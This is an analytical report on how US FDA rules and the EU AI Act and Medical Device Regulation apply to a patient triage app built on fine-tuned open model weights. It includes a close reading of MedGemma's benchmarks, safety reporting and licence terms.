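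#### Detecting changes to someone else's model

The FDA recognises that a third-party model can determine a product's safety-critical behaviour, such as what it refuses to answer, and that the model's developer may change the model after the product is on sale. The agency asks how makers should detect and evaluate such changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible ways to do this. In a 2024 submission to the FDA, Innolitics proposed rerunning a performance test every night to detect when a cloud vendor had changed its model without notice.

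After detecting a change, a maker could repeat its original benchmarks and compare the results. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options for handling the change, from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A middle option is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes certain future changes in its original application and may then make them without a new one. Hall Render points out that changes to generative products may be hard to specify far enough in advance.

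These concerns mostly apply to hosted models. C's own copy of B's weights stays fixed, and switching to a new version is a design change that C controls and must verify. Detecting changes matters if C pays a cloud company to run the model, because that company might compress the weights or update the surrounding software.

C's greater difficulty is finding out about faults. If A's next release corrects a confusion between adult and child doses, C's old copy will still have the fault, and a nightly test for changes won't detect it because the copy hasn't changed. C would have to follow A's and B's release notes and check whether each reported fault affects its app.

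### A master file for foundation models

The FDA has proposed a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File to close the information gap between model developers and product makers. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information without showing it to the device maker. The maker cites the file in its own application with the supplier's permission, and FDA reviewers then read it. In Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to a gel capsule company that may not want to reveal its ingredients to a drug company, even though the FDA needs to know them to assess the drug.

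An arrangement like this is needed because model developers often treat details of their models as proprietary. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) made this point about AI in drug development, where a developer may find it technically or commercially infeasible to give a drug company enough access. One file could also serve many products built on the same model, so their makers would not each have to submit the same information.

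According to Hall Render and Innolitics, the file could include:

- the model's architecture and the origins of its training data;
- supported uses, known limitations and ways in which the model fails;
- results on health benchmarks, including results for subgroups of patients;
- safety guardrails;
- commitments to give notice of updates, and whether audit logs are available.

The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Its information does not show whether a particular product is safe, because safety also depends on the product's prompts, filters, users and purpose. Even if the file showed that the model answers 90% of cardiology questions correctly, C would still have to show that its app recognises chest pain when a frightened patient describes it badly.

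In the paper, the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics suggests that developers could compete for medical customers by making their models easier to get through FDA review. This might motivate a company that sells access to a hosted model, since device makers are its customers. It is less likely to motivate Company A, which earns nothing from C's download and would have to prepare the file, update it and handle requests for permission to cite it. A large company that releases a model specifically for medical developers, as Google did with MedGemma 2, has more reason to file.

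C would also need less of the file than the maker of a product built on a hosted model, because C can see the architecture, run any benchmark itself, test subgroups of patients and keep its own logs. But C cannot learn from the weights where the training data came from or which failures A found during development. A confidential file would suit this information well if A were willing to show it to a regulator but not to the public. Otherwise, A could publish it in the model card, where every product maker could use it without asking permission.

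Fine-tuning makes a file even less useful, because A's file would describe the original model and C uses B's version. The architecture and the origins of A's training data would still be relevant, but B's training may have changed the benchmark results and weakened the safeguards. The FDA would need a second file from B, which may be a university group or a few volunteers with no experience of device regulation. The proposal therefore helps least with products built on a long chain of open models, where the maker knows least about the model's history.

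### The comments and the FDA's next steps

The public comment period ended on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. Vaidya's (2026) *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* reports that hospitals and doctors' groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This argument supports the existing rule for C's app if "makers" means C. It is weaker if "makers" means A, because A knows its model well but has never seen the app.

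The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include model providers, device makers and health systems, supports assessing a product's risk by how independently it works and the consequences of its errors, but objects to using that assessment to decide a device's legal class or route to market. It also wants tests of specific tasks under defined conditions of use instead of broad claims of "competency". Such a test would suit C's app, which has one main job. The Chamber also asks the FDA not to presume that a product is riskier because patients use it. That request is harder to accept for an app that patients use at home, with no clinician to catch a mistake.

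Industry and clinicians had disagreed along similar lines before. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the device industry group AdvaMed says the FDA's existing powers are sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wants the agency to update its pathways. In an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, covered by MedTech Dive, hospitals argued that monitoring was the manufacturer's job. The device makers' association MDMA replied that "locked" models, which do not change on their own, may not need monitoring after release. Products built on downloaded weights could benefit from such an exemption, but granting it to all of them would be a mistake, because C's patients and the guidelines its app retrieves can change while the weights stay the same.

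Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA has since listed AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. The listing does not guarantee guidance on third-party models. Covington expects formal policy on generative AI to take months or years, and points out that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to important guidance only years later. In that case the FDA first made policy through decisions on individual products, accepting the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them. Makers such as C may likewise learn from the next few clearances what evidence the FDA will accept for a third-party model, well before any guidance appears.

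## Who must test, and who must document, under European rules

The FDA regulates the finished device and ordinarily places no duties on the developer of the model inside it. European law has rules for both, and people often confuse the question of who provides the medical AI system with the question of who provides the model it runs on. Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (roughly, a foundation model), or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even if it is free. Company C is the provider of the triage app, and Company A is the provider of the model it runs on.

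The provider of a medical AI system has to test it. The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document it, and an open-source licence removes much of that duty. It is less clear which duties apply to Company B as a fine-tuner. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, treats fine-tuners as a separate group from model providers, integrators and deployers, but the Act has no separate set of duties for them.

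### Company C's duties as manufacturer

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer is the company that makes a device, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. C is the manufacturer of the triage app. Article 10 requires a manufacturer to run a quality system, manage risks throughout the device's life, evaluate the device clinically, keep technical documentation and monitor the device after sale. These duties already apply, regardless of any change to the AI Act's timetable.

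Annex I of the Regulation requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use. The manufacturer must verify that the software meets its specification and validate that it suits the people who will use it. Repeatability is difficult for a language model. C can set the temperature to zero, so the same words nearly always produce the same answer. But two patients with the same chest pain will describe it differently, and C must show that both get safe advice.

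Annex II lists what goes into the technical file. For software, this includes summary results of all tests the manufacturer ran before release, both in-house and in a simulated or real user environment. The evidence must concern the software as it runs in the finished device. As in the United States, A's and B's own results can only serve as background.

C must also carry out a clinical evaluation, which EU guidance on software divides into three parts. C must show a sound scientific link between the symptoms the app asks about and the urgency it reports, that the app correctly processes what patients type, and that patients who use it get the intended benefit. The Regulation generally requires a new clinical investigation only for implants and class III devices. For a class IIa or IIb app, C has to justify the amount of clinical evidence it relies on, and a notified body reviews the justification.

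A notified body may also audit a manufacturer's suppliers on their premises where appropriate. However, the Regulation gives C no power to make A or B let anyone in. It places no duties on A or B as suppliers, though B would become a manufacturer if it offered its model as a medical device.

### The download as software of unknown provenance

C also needs a way to fit someone else's model into its own development process. Most makers of medical software follow IEC 62304, an international standard for the software life cycle. The standard is voluntary, but notified bodies generally treat it as the state of the art. Its term for a part like B's model is "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. This includes generally available software that nobody developed for this device, and software without adequate records of its development. B's model fits both descriptions because B trained it for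 medicine but not for C's app, and C has no records of B's development process or A's.

The standard permits SOUP. Depending on how much harm the software could do, C must record the model's exact version and system requirements, as in the FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, and must also:

- specify what the model must do in the app, and how well;
- work out how a failure or an unexpected output could harm someone;
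- review any published list of known faults in that version;
- plan for updates, fixes and the end of support.

To decide how many of these steps apply, C must assume that the software will fail and ask what harm could follow despite safeguards outside the software, such as a clinician who checks each answer. The triage app has no such safeguards, so a failure could kill someone, and C must follow the standard's strictest requirements.

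Two of the steps are harder for a language model than for ordinary software. The first is specifying requirements. No one can specify completely what a model that answers free text should do, as a developer could for a component that converts dates, so C has to write narrower, measurable requirements. For example, C might require the app to advise emergency care in at least 99% of test cases that contain a warning sign from a fixed list. The second is reviewing known faults. Software projects often keep public lists of bugs by version, but models usually have no such list, and a lack of published faults may only mean that nobody has looked.

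If C fine-tuned B's model itself, it would have full records of that training, but the weights it started from would still be SOUP.

### What high-risk status adds

Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes an AI system high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, which include the Medical Device Regulation. The law that covers the product must also require an outside body to assess it. C's app meets both conditions because it is a device in class IIa or higher. A class I device does not become high-risk under Article 6(1).

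Makers of larger devices with an AI part have to decide whether that part is a "safety component". According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines define this term independently of other EU product laws. C does not have to decide this because its app is the whole device.

High-risk status brings requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9 contains the main testing rule, which requires C to test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that were chosen before testing and suit the intended purpose. This rule is more specific than anything in the Medical Device Regulation, and it suits a product whose answers vary.

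The data rules in Article 10 are harder for C to satisfy. They set quality criteria for training, validation and test data, and C has never seen the 15 trillion tokens that A used. Under Article 10(6), the criteria apply only to test data if the development of a system does not use "techniques involving the training of AI models". C could argue that it trained nothing, but this argument is doubtful because the app depends on a trained model, whoever trained it. C would be wise to ensure that its own test data meet the criteria and to record whatever A and B have published about theirs.

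The notified body that assesses C's app as a device also checks it against the AI Act, so C does not need a second approval. Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body that is not satisfied with a provider's tests can ask for more, and where appropriate must run adequate tests itself. It may also request access to the training data and, as a last resort, to the model and its parameters. Because the weights are open, C can hand over the parameters immediately, which the maker of a product built on a hosted model usually cannot do, but C has no access to A's training data.

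C may also test the app in real conditions before release, alone or with a prospective deployer such as Hospital D. The AI Act's route for such tests opened to medical devices only in July 2026, and the device rules on clinical studies still apply.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the current timetable. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

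| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine those providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers of models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under device law to apply for designation under the AI Act |
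| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |

C might also have to meet the December 2027 date. Annex III also lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", and an app that tells people at home whether to go to hospital could be one. The European Union specified in the Omnibus that a system under both headings follows the device approval procedure, but not which starting date applies. A cautious maker would plan for the earlier date.

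Products already on the market get more time. If C launches its app before the high-risk duties begin, those duties will apply only once C significantly changes the design. C holds its own copy of the weights, so it could leave the design unchanged for years, and the rule gives it a reason to keep the old weights even after A releases safer ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This might include the app if D is a public hospital.

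The Commission may limit some of the duties before they apply. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where it will limit AI Act requirements because a product law already gives equal or better protection. The requirements on risk management and quality systems are likely candidates, because the Medical Device Regulation already has detailed rules on both. By 1 August 2027 the Commission must also publish guidelines on combining the two sets of rules.

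The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is the December 2025 proposal that would soften Rule 11. It would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws (Annex I). Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to Section B products, and the EU writes equivalent requirements into the product law instead. The Omnibus made this change for machinery but left medical devices in Section A. The Commission's proposal has no legal effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so C should plan for August 2028 but follow the negotiations.

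### Becoming a provider by purpose alone

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, and takes on a provider's duties, if it puts its name on somebody else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The last rule expressly covers "a general-purpose AI system", such as an ordinary chatbot.

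*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) illustrates this with a recruiting tool. A company licenses a general chatbot, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company has not altered the chatbot, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. C would also have become a provider if it had built its app by putting a triage prompt on top of A's public chatbot.

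The outcome is less clear when the purpose emerges from everyday use. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and some personnel staff use it to compare job candidates. Schnurr warns that a low threshold here would turn many ordinary users into providers. A hospital whose nurses use a general assistant to sort patients' messages by urgency would face the same uncertainty.

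Article 25 also affects updates. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment, but the provider need not repeat tests on anything it leaves untouched. Replacing B's model with a newer version could easily qualify, because the model writes the advice. C could reduce this problem by planning for the replacement in its original assessment, much as it could with a change control plan under FDA rules.

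The rule works less well when several systems depend on each other. Schnurr describes a hospital where one tool scores the risk of surgery, and a second uses that score to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. The first tool's provider recalibrates it on newer patients. This is probably not a substantial modification, because the provider had said it would do so. But the second tool was tested with the old scores, and its alarms may now come too late. The Act does not make clear who must test the two tools together.

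A company that loses its provider role under Article 25 must still help the new provider. Since the Omnibus, this help includes supplying technical documentation, reporting known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. That would be very useful to C, but the duty applies to the provider of an earlier AI system, and a file of weights is a model rather than a system. A provider can also avoid the duty by clearly stating that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

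### What the provider of a model must do

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) classify a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. They exclude models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing speech. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them when it enforces the Act.

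Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, and the provider is the company that developed the model, not the repository. The rules apply to A even if it is outside the EU, unless it clearly excludes the EU from its release. If A does exclude the EU, and C then builds the model into an app and sells it there, the Commission would treat C as the provider of both the model and the app. C should therefore first check A's licence for such an exclusion.

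Article 53 gives the provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

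Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

None of these duties requires A to run a safety test. A must record how it tested the model and what it found, but Article 53 does not set a minimum amount of testing or require testing on medical questions. The information for companies such as C is more useful, because it would fill some of the gaps in C's file. According to the European Commission, this information covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, instructions for integration, and the type and origin of the training data.

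Only Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, and it covers only models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods that include adversarial testing, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

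A's model is at about one-fourteenth of the 10^25 threshold. With the same training data, it would need roughly 111 billion parameters instead of 8 billion to reach the threshold. Even then, A would not have to test whether the model recognises a heart attack from a patient's description. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to public health only on a large scale, and a fault in one company's triage app would rarely qualify.

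### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from preparing documentation for authorities and from giving information to companies that build on the model. A similar rule exempts them from appointing a representative in the EU. The EU reasons that anyone can already inspect an open model. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

To qualify, A must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The table shows how the European Commission treats common terms.

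| Term | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Users must share modified versions on comparable terms | Yes |
| Proportionate safety restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to the public | Yes |
| Optional paid support or premium versions | Yes |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| No redistribution | No |
| An extra licence above a certain number of users | No |
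| A separate commercial licence for particular uses | No |
| Access only through the developer's own site, with fees or advertisements | No |

Whether a restriction on medical use disqualifies a model depends on the restriction. A clause that bans clinical use unless the user buys another licence would disqualify it. A ban on clinical use without regulatory approval might be accepted as a safety restriction, but the Commission would expect it to be proportionate and based on objective criteria. These examples don't settle whether Google's terms for its medical models qualify.

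Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, but neither duty concerns safety. The European Commission explains that both apply because releasing a model's weights may reveal little about its training data. C may learn from the summary which broad kinds of text A used, but probably not whether they included a particular set of medical questions.

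The conditions for the exemption help C a little more, because A must publish usage information that describes at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and its limitations. This is less than A would otherwise owe C, particularly about the origin of the data. C therefore has a stronger legal claim to information about a model with a restrictive licence than about a truly open one. C can inspect an open model's architecture without documentation, but still needs documentation of the training data and of faults that A found during development, because C cannot learn about those from the weights.

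### The one-third rule and Company B

The Act does not specify when a company that fine-tunes a model, as B does, becomes the provider of the new model. The European Commission considers a company that modifies a model to be the new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

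A standard approximation for the training computation of a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For the example, this gives:

- Company A: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations
- Threshold for B: one third of A's total = 2.4 × 10^23 operations
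- Company B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^19 operations

B falls short of the threshold by a factor of 5,000. The number of parameters is the same on both sides and cancels out, so to meet the threshold B would have needed to train on a third as many tokens as A, or 5 trillion. It used 1 billion. If B could neither find out nor estimate A's total, the Commission would use a third of 10^23 as the threshold instead, and B would still fall short by a factor of about 700.

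B is therefore not the provider of a general-purpose model and has no documentation duties under Article 53. If it had crossed the threshold, it would have had to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, and the open-source exemption might have removed most of that duty. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

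The amount of computation is a reasonable guide to whether a model has gained broad new abilities, but a poor guide to whether it is still safe for patients. Safeguards can weaken accidentally, as Özcan and colleagues describe, without training on trillions of tokens. The one-third rule leaves such changes to whoever builds the product, so C has to find them by testing, without any documents from B to guide the search.

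C did no training at all, yet it has by far the heaviest duties.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 7.2 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^19 | 0 |
| Provider of the general-purpose model? | Yes | No | No |
| Provider of the medical AI system? | No | No, unless it offers a medical product itself | Yes |
| Tests that EU law requires | None | None | Tests of the whole app, including the model |
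| Documents that EU law requires | Copyright policy and training summary; more if the licence does not qualify | None under Article 53 | Full technical documentation |

### Whether Company A has to help Company C

Article 25(4) might still give C a claim on A. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a part of it to specify "by written agreement" the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Parts that a supplier makes public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but only if they are components "other than general-purpose AI models". Read literally, the article therefore requires A to make an agreement with C.

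The Omnibus strengthened this reading by adding "AI model" to the list of things a third party might supply and by allowing fines for breaches. These changes seem to have been deliberate, since MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable.

This is hard to reconcile with Article 53(2), which spares A from preparing information for companies that build on its model. One answer is that Article 53 covers documents for everyone who might use the model, while Article 25(4) covers help for one company with a high-risk product. The wording supports this answer, but the result is strange. A does not have to write a general guide for its users, yet it might have to negotiate separately with every company that puts its model into a medical device, and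 it has no way of knowing who they are.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes a narrower reading, in which a supplier should have duties under Article 25(4) only if it has a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. Schnurr argues that a company cannot make an agreement with a supplier that it cannot identify or that does not know about the product. Without this limit, duties meant for high-risk products could spread to much of the digital economy. Under this reading, information would pass along the chain, with each company asking its own supplier. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Microsoft and Apple, which might benefit from a narrow reading, although Schnurr alone is responsible for its conclusions.

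Schnurr's proposal is practical for companies that buy from each other. It does not help C, because no link in its chain has a contract beyond a standard licence. It would also give the exception almost no effect. Lawmakers deliberately kept open-source general-purpose models within the duty, but people who download such models rarely have a contract with the developer about their product. If the duty required one, it would hardly ever apply to those models. The literal reading is therefore the better interpretation of the text, though it is harder to put into practice.

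Enforcement is a bigger problem than interpretation. Article 25 starts to apply to medical devices on 2 August 2028, after which a national authority could in principle fine A. But if A is outside the EU and its model qualifies for the open-source exemption, A does not need a representative in the EU, so the authority may have nobody to contact. C can also complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but the Office's powers over model providers mainly concern their duties under Articles 53 to 55, which A may already have met.

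C is much easier for an authority to reach than A. Article 25(4) applies to both parties, so C could also be in breach if it sells a high-risk system without an agreement. An authority enforcing the rule might therefore act against C, which asked for help, rather than A, which ignored the request. Fining C for A's silence would be unfair, but the text does not rule it out.

B's model is probably still a general-purpose model, since training on a billion tokens of medical text would not remove its other abilities. If so, the open-source exception does not protect B, and B also owes C an agreement. But the new fines cover "providers and operators". B is not the model's provider under the one-third rule, and the Act's list of operators does not include mere suppliers. B may therefore face no penalty for failing to make the agreement.

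Official guidance could settle some of this. The Commission has planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, but they were still in preparation in June 2026, according to Schnurr. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft guidelines from around the time the Omnibus appeared, on which systems are high-risk and on transparency. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms for contracts between suppliers and providers.

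Model contract terms could make the duty workable for free downloads. A could publish a standard agreement alongside its weights, and C could accept it without negotiation. The agreement might include a list of known failures, a description of A's tests and an address for questions. Schnurr suggests that a supplier could give more sensitive details, such as the sources of training data, to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the product maker. This resembles the FDA's proposed master file, but Article 25(4) does not provide for it. Until such terms exist, C can write to A and B, keep a record of the requests and any replies, and choose a different model if its own tests cannot make up for the missing answers.

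## Finding out what the model's developer has tested

Before Company C sends questions to a model's developer, it should read what the developer has already published, which is usually a model card and a licence, and sometimes a technical report. The card and the report describe the developer's tests. The licence sets out what C may do with the model and who bears the cost if the tests missed something.

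Suppose C is considering replacing B's model with MedGemma 1.5, a medical model with 4 billion parameters that Google released in January 2026. Google made it by training its own general model, Gemma 3, on medical text and images, so Google fills the roles of both Company A and Company B. MedGemma 2 succeeded it only days ago, so most products now in development will have started from an earlier version.

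### Matching the documents to the weights

Anyone can upload a copy of an open model. One user's copy of MedGemma 1.5 on Hugging Face has a model card that names Google as the author, but that doesn't prove the weights are the ones Google tested. C should download the model from Google's page, or at least check that its copy has the same hash as Google's file.

Test results depend on a model's settings as well as its weights. According to the release notes in the model card, Google changed the default settings on 23 January 2026, ten days after release, so that the model always picks the most probable next token. Before that, it chose partly at random. Google had run its benchmarks at temperature zero, which has the same effect as the new default. A company that downloaded the model in those first ten days and kept the defaults was therefore not running it the way Google had tested it.

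Compressing a model creates another version of it. The smaller MedGemma 2 model scored 82.3% on the licensing-style questions of MedQA, against 69.1% for its predecessor, according to *MedGemma 2* (Redacción Médica, 2026). A compressed build of 4 to 5 gigabytes runs offline on phones. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google has published no accuracy scores for that build, so a company that ships it cannot rely on the 82.3% score.

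### What the benchmark scores mean

*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), by Google's own researchers Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, gives the fullest set of results for MedGemma 1.5. The table shows some of the text scores, in per cent. Qwen3 VL 4B is a general model of the same size from Alibaba, and Gemini 3 Pro is a much larger hosted model from Google.

| Test | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3 VL 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
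|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing-style questions) | 64.4 | 69.1 | 76.8 | 95.1 |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 73.4 | 67.6 | 74.8 | 82.2 |
| MedXpertQA, text only (expert-level questions) | 14.2 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 78.2 |
| AfriMed-QA (questions from African medicine) | 52.0 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| EHRQA (questions about synthetic patient records) | 67.6 | 89.6 | 87.3 | 95.2 |
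| EHRNoteQA (questions about real discharge summaries) | 79.4 | 80.4 | 90.6 | 95.0 |

The general model beats the medical one on every test in the table except EHRQA, even though Google's researchers adjusted the prompts by hand to suit MedGemma. MedGemma 1.5 is much better with images. It scored 76.8% at grading eye disease from retinal photographs, for example, against 41.9% for Qwen. C's triage app handles only text, so C should not assume a model trained for medicine is the better choice.

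The two tests on patient records show why C also needs to know what a model was trained on. MedGemma 1.5 scored 22 points higher than its predecessor on EHRQA, a gain the researchers highlight in their summary. But they had also trained it on 9,809 question-and-answer pairs from the EHRQA dataset, which were not used to train the earlier 4-billion-parameter model. The test questions were separate from these pairs but of the same kind. On EHRNoteQA, which the researchers list as data not used at any stage of development, the gain was one point. The one-point gain is a better guide to how the model would handle Hospital D's records.

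Sample size is also easy to overlook. The AfriMed-QA test had only 25 questions, so the rise from 52% to 56% is one more correct answer. With so few questions, a score of 56% is consistent with a true accuracy between about 37% and 73%.

Even Google's own documents differ in places. On the version of MedXpertQA that includes images, MedGemma 1.5 scores 26.4% in the technical report and 20.9% in the card. Different prompts may explain the gap, since Sellergren and colleagues note that changing the prompt sometimes significantly affected scores. Google warns in the card that MedGemma may be more sensitive to the exact prompt than Gemma 3. C can't use either figure to predict how the model will perform in its app, because it will write its own prompt.

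None of these tests measures whether the model tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. Google's card lists HealthSearchQA, a set of 3,173 commonly searched health questions, as a data source but gives no score on it.

### The safety results

Google tested MedGemma 1.5 in four areas: child safety, content safety (such as violence and hate speech), representational harms (such as stereotypes) and "general medical harms", which include inaccurate or potentially harmful answers. Several teams tried to provoke failures. Google also ran "assurance evaluations", in which staff outside the development team use prompts that the developers never see, so the developers can't train the model to pass the test.

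The results are much less detailed than the method. Google reports "safe levels of performance" for child safety, content safety and representational harms, compared with earlier Gemma models. That sentence omits medical harms, the category that matters most for C. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* also omits them, so the omission is not an error in the Hugging Face copy.

Google may simply have reused a sentence from another model's card, so the omission does not mean that the model failed. The MedGemma 1 card also gives results for audio input, which that model does not accept. This suggests that at least part of the passage came from elsewhere. Google also says that MedGemma 1.5 produced "minimal policy violations" overall, which could include medical harms, but without a rate, "minimal" could mean many things. C therefore has no usable result for medical harm and should treat the model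 as untested for it.

Google ran the safety tests without filters, so the results apply to the model's weights alone, which are what C would download. The results may no longer apply once somebody fine-tunes the model.

Google tested MedGemma's safety mainly with English prompts. According to Faisal, Jacaranda Health, a non-profit, has fine-tuned the model for a maternal health text service in Tanzania. Most people there speak Swahili, and Google's results provide little evidence of how safely the model answers in that language.

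### Conversations and other stated limits

Google states in MedGemma's model card that the model "has not been evaluated or optimized for multi-turn applications", meaning conversations in which the model answers more than once. A triage app usually needs several turns. A patient might mention a headache first and a stiff neck three messages later, and the app has to connect the two.

Yet Google's *MedGemma*, an overview for developers, lists patient interviewing and triage among the uses they might adapt the model for. The two statements are compatible, because Google expects developers to validate whatever they build, but a company that read only the overview could easily miss the problem. This matters in practice because AIIMS New Delhi, a large public hospital, is adapting MedGemma for outpatient triage, according to Faisal. Other uses are closer to what Google tested. The Decoder's *Google's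 MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* reports that Taiwan's National Health Insurance Administration has used the model to analyse more than 30,000 pathology reports, which does not require a conversation.

Some of the stated limits may be out of date. Google also writes in the card that it has not evaluated MedGemma on tasks with several images, but it reports scores there on CT scans, which the model reads as a series of images. The warning about conversations could also date from an earlier version. C should still treat it as current, because the card contains no multi-turn results.

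The broadest limit is that Google does not intend the model's outputs to directly inform diagnosis, treatment or patient management, and it expects developers to adapt and validate the model first. Google also says in the overview that adapting the model by prompt alone requires as much validation as any other method, so leaving the weights unchanged would not justify C skipping tests.

### Google's licence, clause by clause

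A company accepts Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) by using any model in the MedGemma family, including MedGemma 2.

Under section 3.1, anyone who distributes the model must, "when applicable", seek authorisation from the relevant health regulator. Distribution includes offering the model's functions over the internet, so C's app counts even though patients never receive the weights. The clause does not require any particular test, but failing to seek a required authorisation breaches the licence as well as device law. If C did not seek authorisation because it wrongly decided that its app was not a device, Google could withdraw C's permission to use the model.

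C would also have to include Google's restrictions in its contract with Hospital D. Fine-tuners have the same duty, so a company that builds on a fine-tuned version of MedGemma has to read both the fine-tuner's terms and Google's. Faisal reports that developers have published more than 1,000 such versions.

Section 3.2 bans any use that could cause a regulator to deem Google a "manufacturer" of a medical device. An ordinary triage app should not have that effect in the United States, because Google's status there depends mainly on its own conduct. The risk would be higher if C advertised the app as Google's AI doctor, which would also breach the trademark clause.

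Section 4.6 poses the more serious risk for C. Google may end the agreement if it reasonably determines that a regulator may consider Google a manufacturer in connection with C's use, even if C has broken no rule. C would then have to stop using the model and delete every copy, so storing the weights would not guarantee C a fixed version. C would need a plan for replacing the model at short notice, and replacing the model in a medical device means repeating much of the testing.

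Section 3.2 also incorporates Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). The policy bans the unlicensed practice of medicine and "automated decisions in domains that affect material or individual rights or well-being", including healthcare. C could argue that its app only advises and the patient decides, and that the ban appears in a list of ways to mislead people, which C does not intend to do. Both arguments are reasonable, but an app that tells people at home whether to go to hospital is close enough to what the policy bans that C should get Google's view in writing. Google may also change the policy after C launches the app.

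Under section 4.3, Google provides the model "as is", with no warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose, and C alone must decide whether the model is suitable. Under section 4.7, the terms are the whole agreement. C would therefore struggle to treat a benchmark score in the card as a contractual promise. Section 4.1 allows Google to update the models but does not oblige it to tell anyone about an update or a fault.

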